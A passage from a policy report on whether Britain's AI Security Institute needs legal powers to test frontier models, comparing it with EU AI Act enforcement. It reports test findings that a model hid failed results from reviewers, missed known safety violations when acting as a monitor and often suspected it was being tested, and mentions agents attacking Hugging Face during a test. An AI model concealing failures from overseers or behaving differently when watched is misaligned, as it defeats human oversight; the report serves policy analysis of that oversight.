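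Britain has neither a legal right of access to models nor a power to stop their release, and Parliament could create one without the other. Today, if AISI found a dangerous ability a week before launch, it could warn the developer and ministers but could not delay the launch. A right of access alone would not change that, but it would at least guarantee AISI the chance to find such a problem. If Parliament created only the power to stop a release, ministers might have to act on the developer's own account of the model.

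Testing before release helps least with the fourth gap, internal use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered them. Testers who arrive shortly before launch may also be measuring an ability the company has already used internally for months.

AISI has long held that the science of evaluation is too new for an outside test to certify a model as safe, so a law requiring proof of safety before release might effectively ban new frontier models. Parliament could more easily require developers to hand over their test results, explain their methods and describe what they had not tested. Officials would still need to understand this material well enough to spot weak arguments in it.

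Mandatory incident reports would give governments more data as well as improve safety. If companies report voluntarily, an increase in reports may only mean that they have become more open. A fixed definition of an incident and a duty to report would make yearly counts easier to compare, though officials would still have to allow for the growing use of AI.

The committee proposes combining targeted legislation with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. It does not expect any single law to be enough, and it accepts that most of the best models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

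### The government's plans

Ministers had announced several measures before the report came out. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, promised wider use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems. Two pilots had already helped fix over a thousand such weaknesses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would study how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government also promised to support AI verification, meaning ways to check a company's claims about how it developed and tested a system.

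Ministers looked to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, for legal duties. They would explore using the bill and the wider regime to deal with AI systems that escape human oversight, and consider how companies should report serious incidents and near misses. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control.

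The bill mainly covers organisations that attackers might target, such as hospitals, energy suppliers, data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government would quickly learn about the damage an AI system had done, but often little about the system itself. A hospital may not know which model an attacker used, and it won't know about recent work in a developer's laboratory. Unless the government extends the reporting duties to developers, the bill would do little to help anyone measure AI capability.

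#### AISI's letter

On 29 November AISI's directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that they believed "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained highly uncertain. AISI published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

Part of their evidence came from AISI's own tests. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When the model itself reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought. In 85% of runs, it suspected it was being tested.

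The evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came from the companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures support perhaps the most important claim in the letter, that companies are already using AI to build its successors, and AISI could not have collected them without the companies' help. If either company stopped publishing its figure, the government would have no legal means of continuing the series.

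#### International principles first

Burnham announced his response on 30 November at the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister. He wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would have four principles, which Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces in a transcript:

- humans can control AI and intervene when it goes wrong
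- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts check how developers manage risks, and might work inside the laboratories
- AI serves the public good, and developers keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them

AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, asked companies to be transparent and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

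September's dispute is a good argument for that order, because the obstacle was the US government, which a British law can't bind but an international agreement might. Shared rules would also make it harder for a developer to avoid British testing by releasing its models elsewhere first. Burnham said some people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed, so he may find the companies easier to persuade than Sunak did in 2023.

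The argument for legislating now is mostly about time. The G20 summit under Britain's presidency is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world can't wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). At AISI's revised doubling time, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become nearly six times as long in a year. The 2023 Bletchley testing agreement also had international support, but it was not legally binding, and within months AISI was struggling to get access to models. The Manchester Compact could run into the same problem if there is no way to enforce it.

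Byrne asked Burnham whether companies would really accept such principles when Anthropic had just redacted much of METR's evidence about its use of AI. Burnham replied that the principles had come out of conversations with the leading laboratories, including Anthropic. That is encouraging, but a company can support independent verification in general and still object when a verifier wants to publish something.

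### How the EU can compel access

The AI Act gives the Commission the powers that AISI lacks, at least for models on the European market. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could only begin enforcing them a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Suppose a company releases a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for presumed systemic risk, and outside scientists find that it is unusually good at breaking into computers. The case could then go through these steps:

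1. The Commission's scientific panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. Under Article 90 it can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or meets the conditions for systemic risk without having been classified that way.
2. The Commission asks the developer for documents and other information under Article 91. The AI Office may talk informally with the developer first.
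3. If the evidence supports it, the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.
4. The AI Office evaluates the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.
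5. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer under Article 93 to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 101 allows fines for companies that intentionally or negligently refuse access, supply misleading information or ignore a required measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

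AISI lacks most of the EU's powers, but those powers are better suited to released models than to unreleased ones. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. EU officials should learn from developers' notifications that a large model is coming, but it is much less certain that they could insist on testing it before release. Britain's voluntary system, when it works, lets the government examine models earlier.

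| | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | if the developer agrees | no clear right |
| Access beyond what customers get | if the developer agrees | can demand it for models on the market |
| Developers' internal documents | if the developer agrees | can demand them |
| Restricting or withdrawing a model | no power | Commission can require it |
| People for evaluation | more than 100 technical staff | evaluation unit of 36 |

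*Powers over general-purpose models in late 2026. The staff figures are not fully comparable, because AISI's technical staff also do other research.*

By early December, there was no widely known case of the Commission using these powers to obtain a model or fine a developer. It doesn't have to announce every request, so it may have made some privately. The prospect of a large fine can also persuade a developer to cooperate before the Commission sends a formal demand.

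Staffing is the weaker part of the European system. Thirty-six people would struggle to examine all the models above the threshold even if they did nothing else, and the panel can only send alerts about dangers that somebody has already noticed. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that effective oversight of AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. Outside experts could help, but the AI Office would still need staff who could choose the right tests and defend the results if a developer challenged them in court.

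Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that occasional inspections are enough for systems that act on their own. In one of their examples, Anthropic had an AI agent run a vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices. But when the Wall Street Journal tried the improved version in its own building, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An inspector who had tested it only at Anthropic would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

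### Trust and compulsion

The best argument for voluntary access is that a law can require a company to hand over a model but can't easily make the company help the testers. Testers might spend days fixing a problem like o1's trouble with tools, when a developer that wants an accurate result could explain it in an afternoon. AISI can't punish anyone, so a company has less to lose by telling it about a worrying result. If the company's answers could lead to fines, its lawyers would probably want to review them first.

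But a voluntary system lets a developer withdraw when testing becomes inconvenient, and the missing results are unlikely to be random. Suppose the leading developer's three successive models can complete hacking tasks of 8, 16 and 32 hours, and it withholds the third from AISI. AISI's chart would stay flat at 16 hours while the real trend continued. AISI could test the third model after release, but perhaps only a version whose safeguards hide some of its ability. One refusal by a leading developer can therefore mislead a regulator that follows trends more than several refusals by weaker developers.

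Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. The institute could help British testing firms become trusted providers, advise departments on what to require when they buy AI, and do more research on verification. This would use its skills well, but it wouldn't give a regulator a reliable series of measurements, because private testing firms have no right to unreleased models either.

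A legal power held in reserve would keep many of the benefits of cooperation. Developers and AISI could keep agreeing the terms of each test, and the government would use the law only if a developer refused or offered too little access. The European system already allows for informal talks before a formal demand. The British power would have to cover unreleased models from the start, since AISI is most at risk of losing access to those. Ministers would also need to settle in advance how the law would work with American reviews, or the next request from the White House could delay access again.

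Britain would then have to decide who holds the power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but that no single body coordinates their work. If AISI became the regulator, companies might stop speaking to it freely. If a new regulator held the power but AISI passed on everything it learned, companies could become about as guarded. AISI could keep its voluntary work confidential while the regulator ran its own compulsory tests, but that would require a second team of skilled testers, whom governments have found hard to hire.
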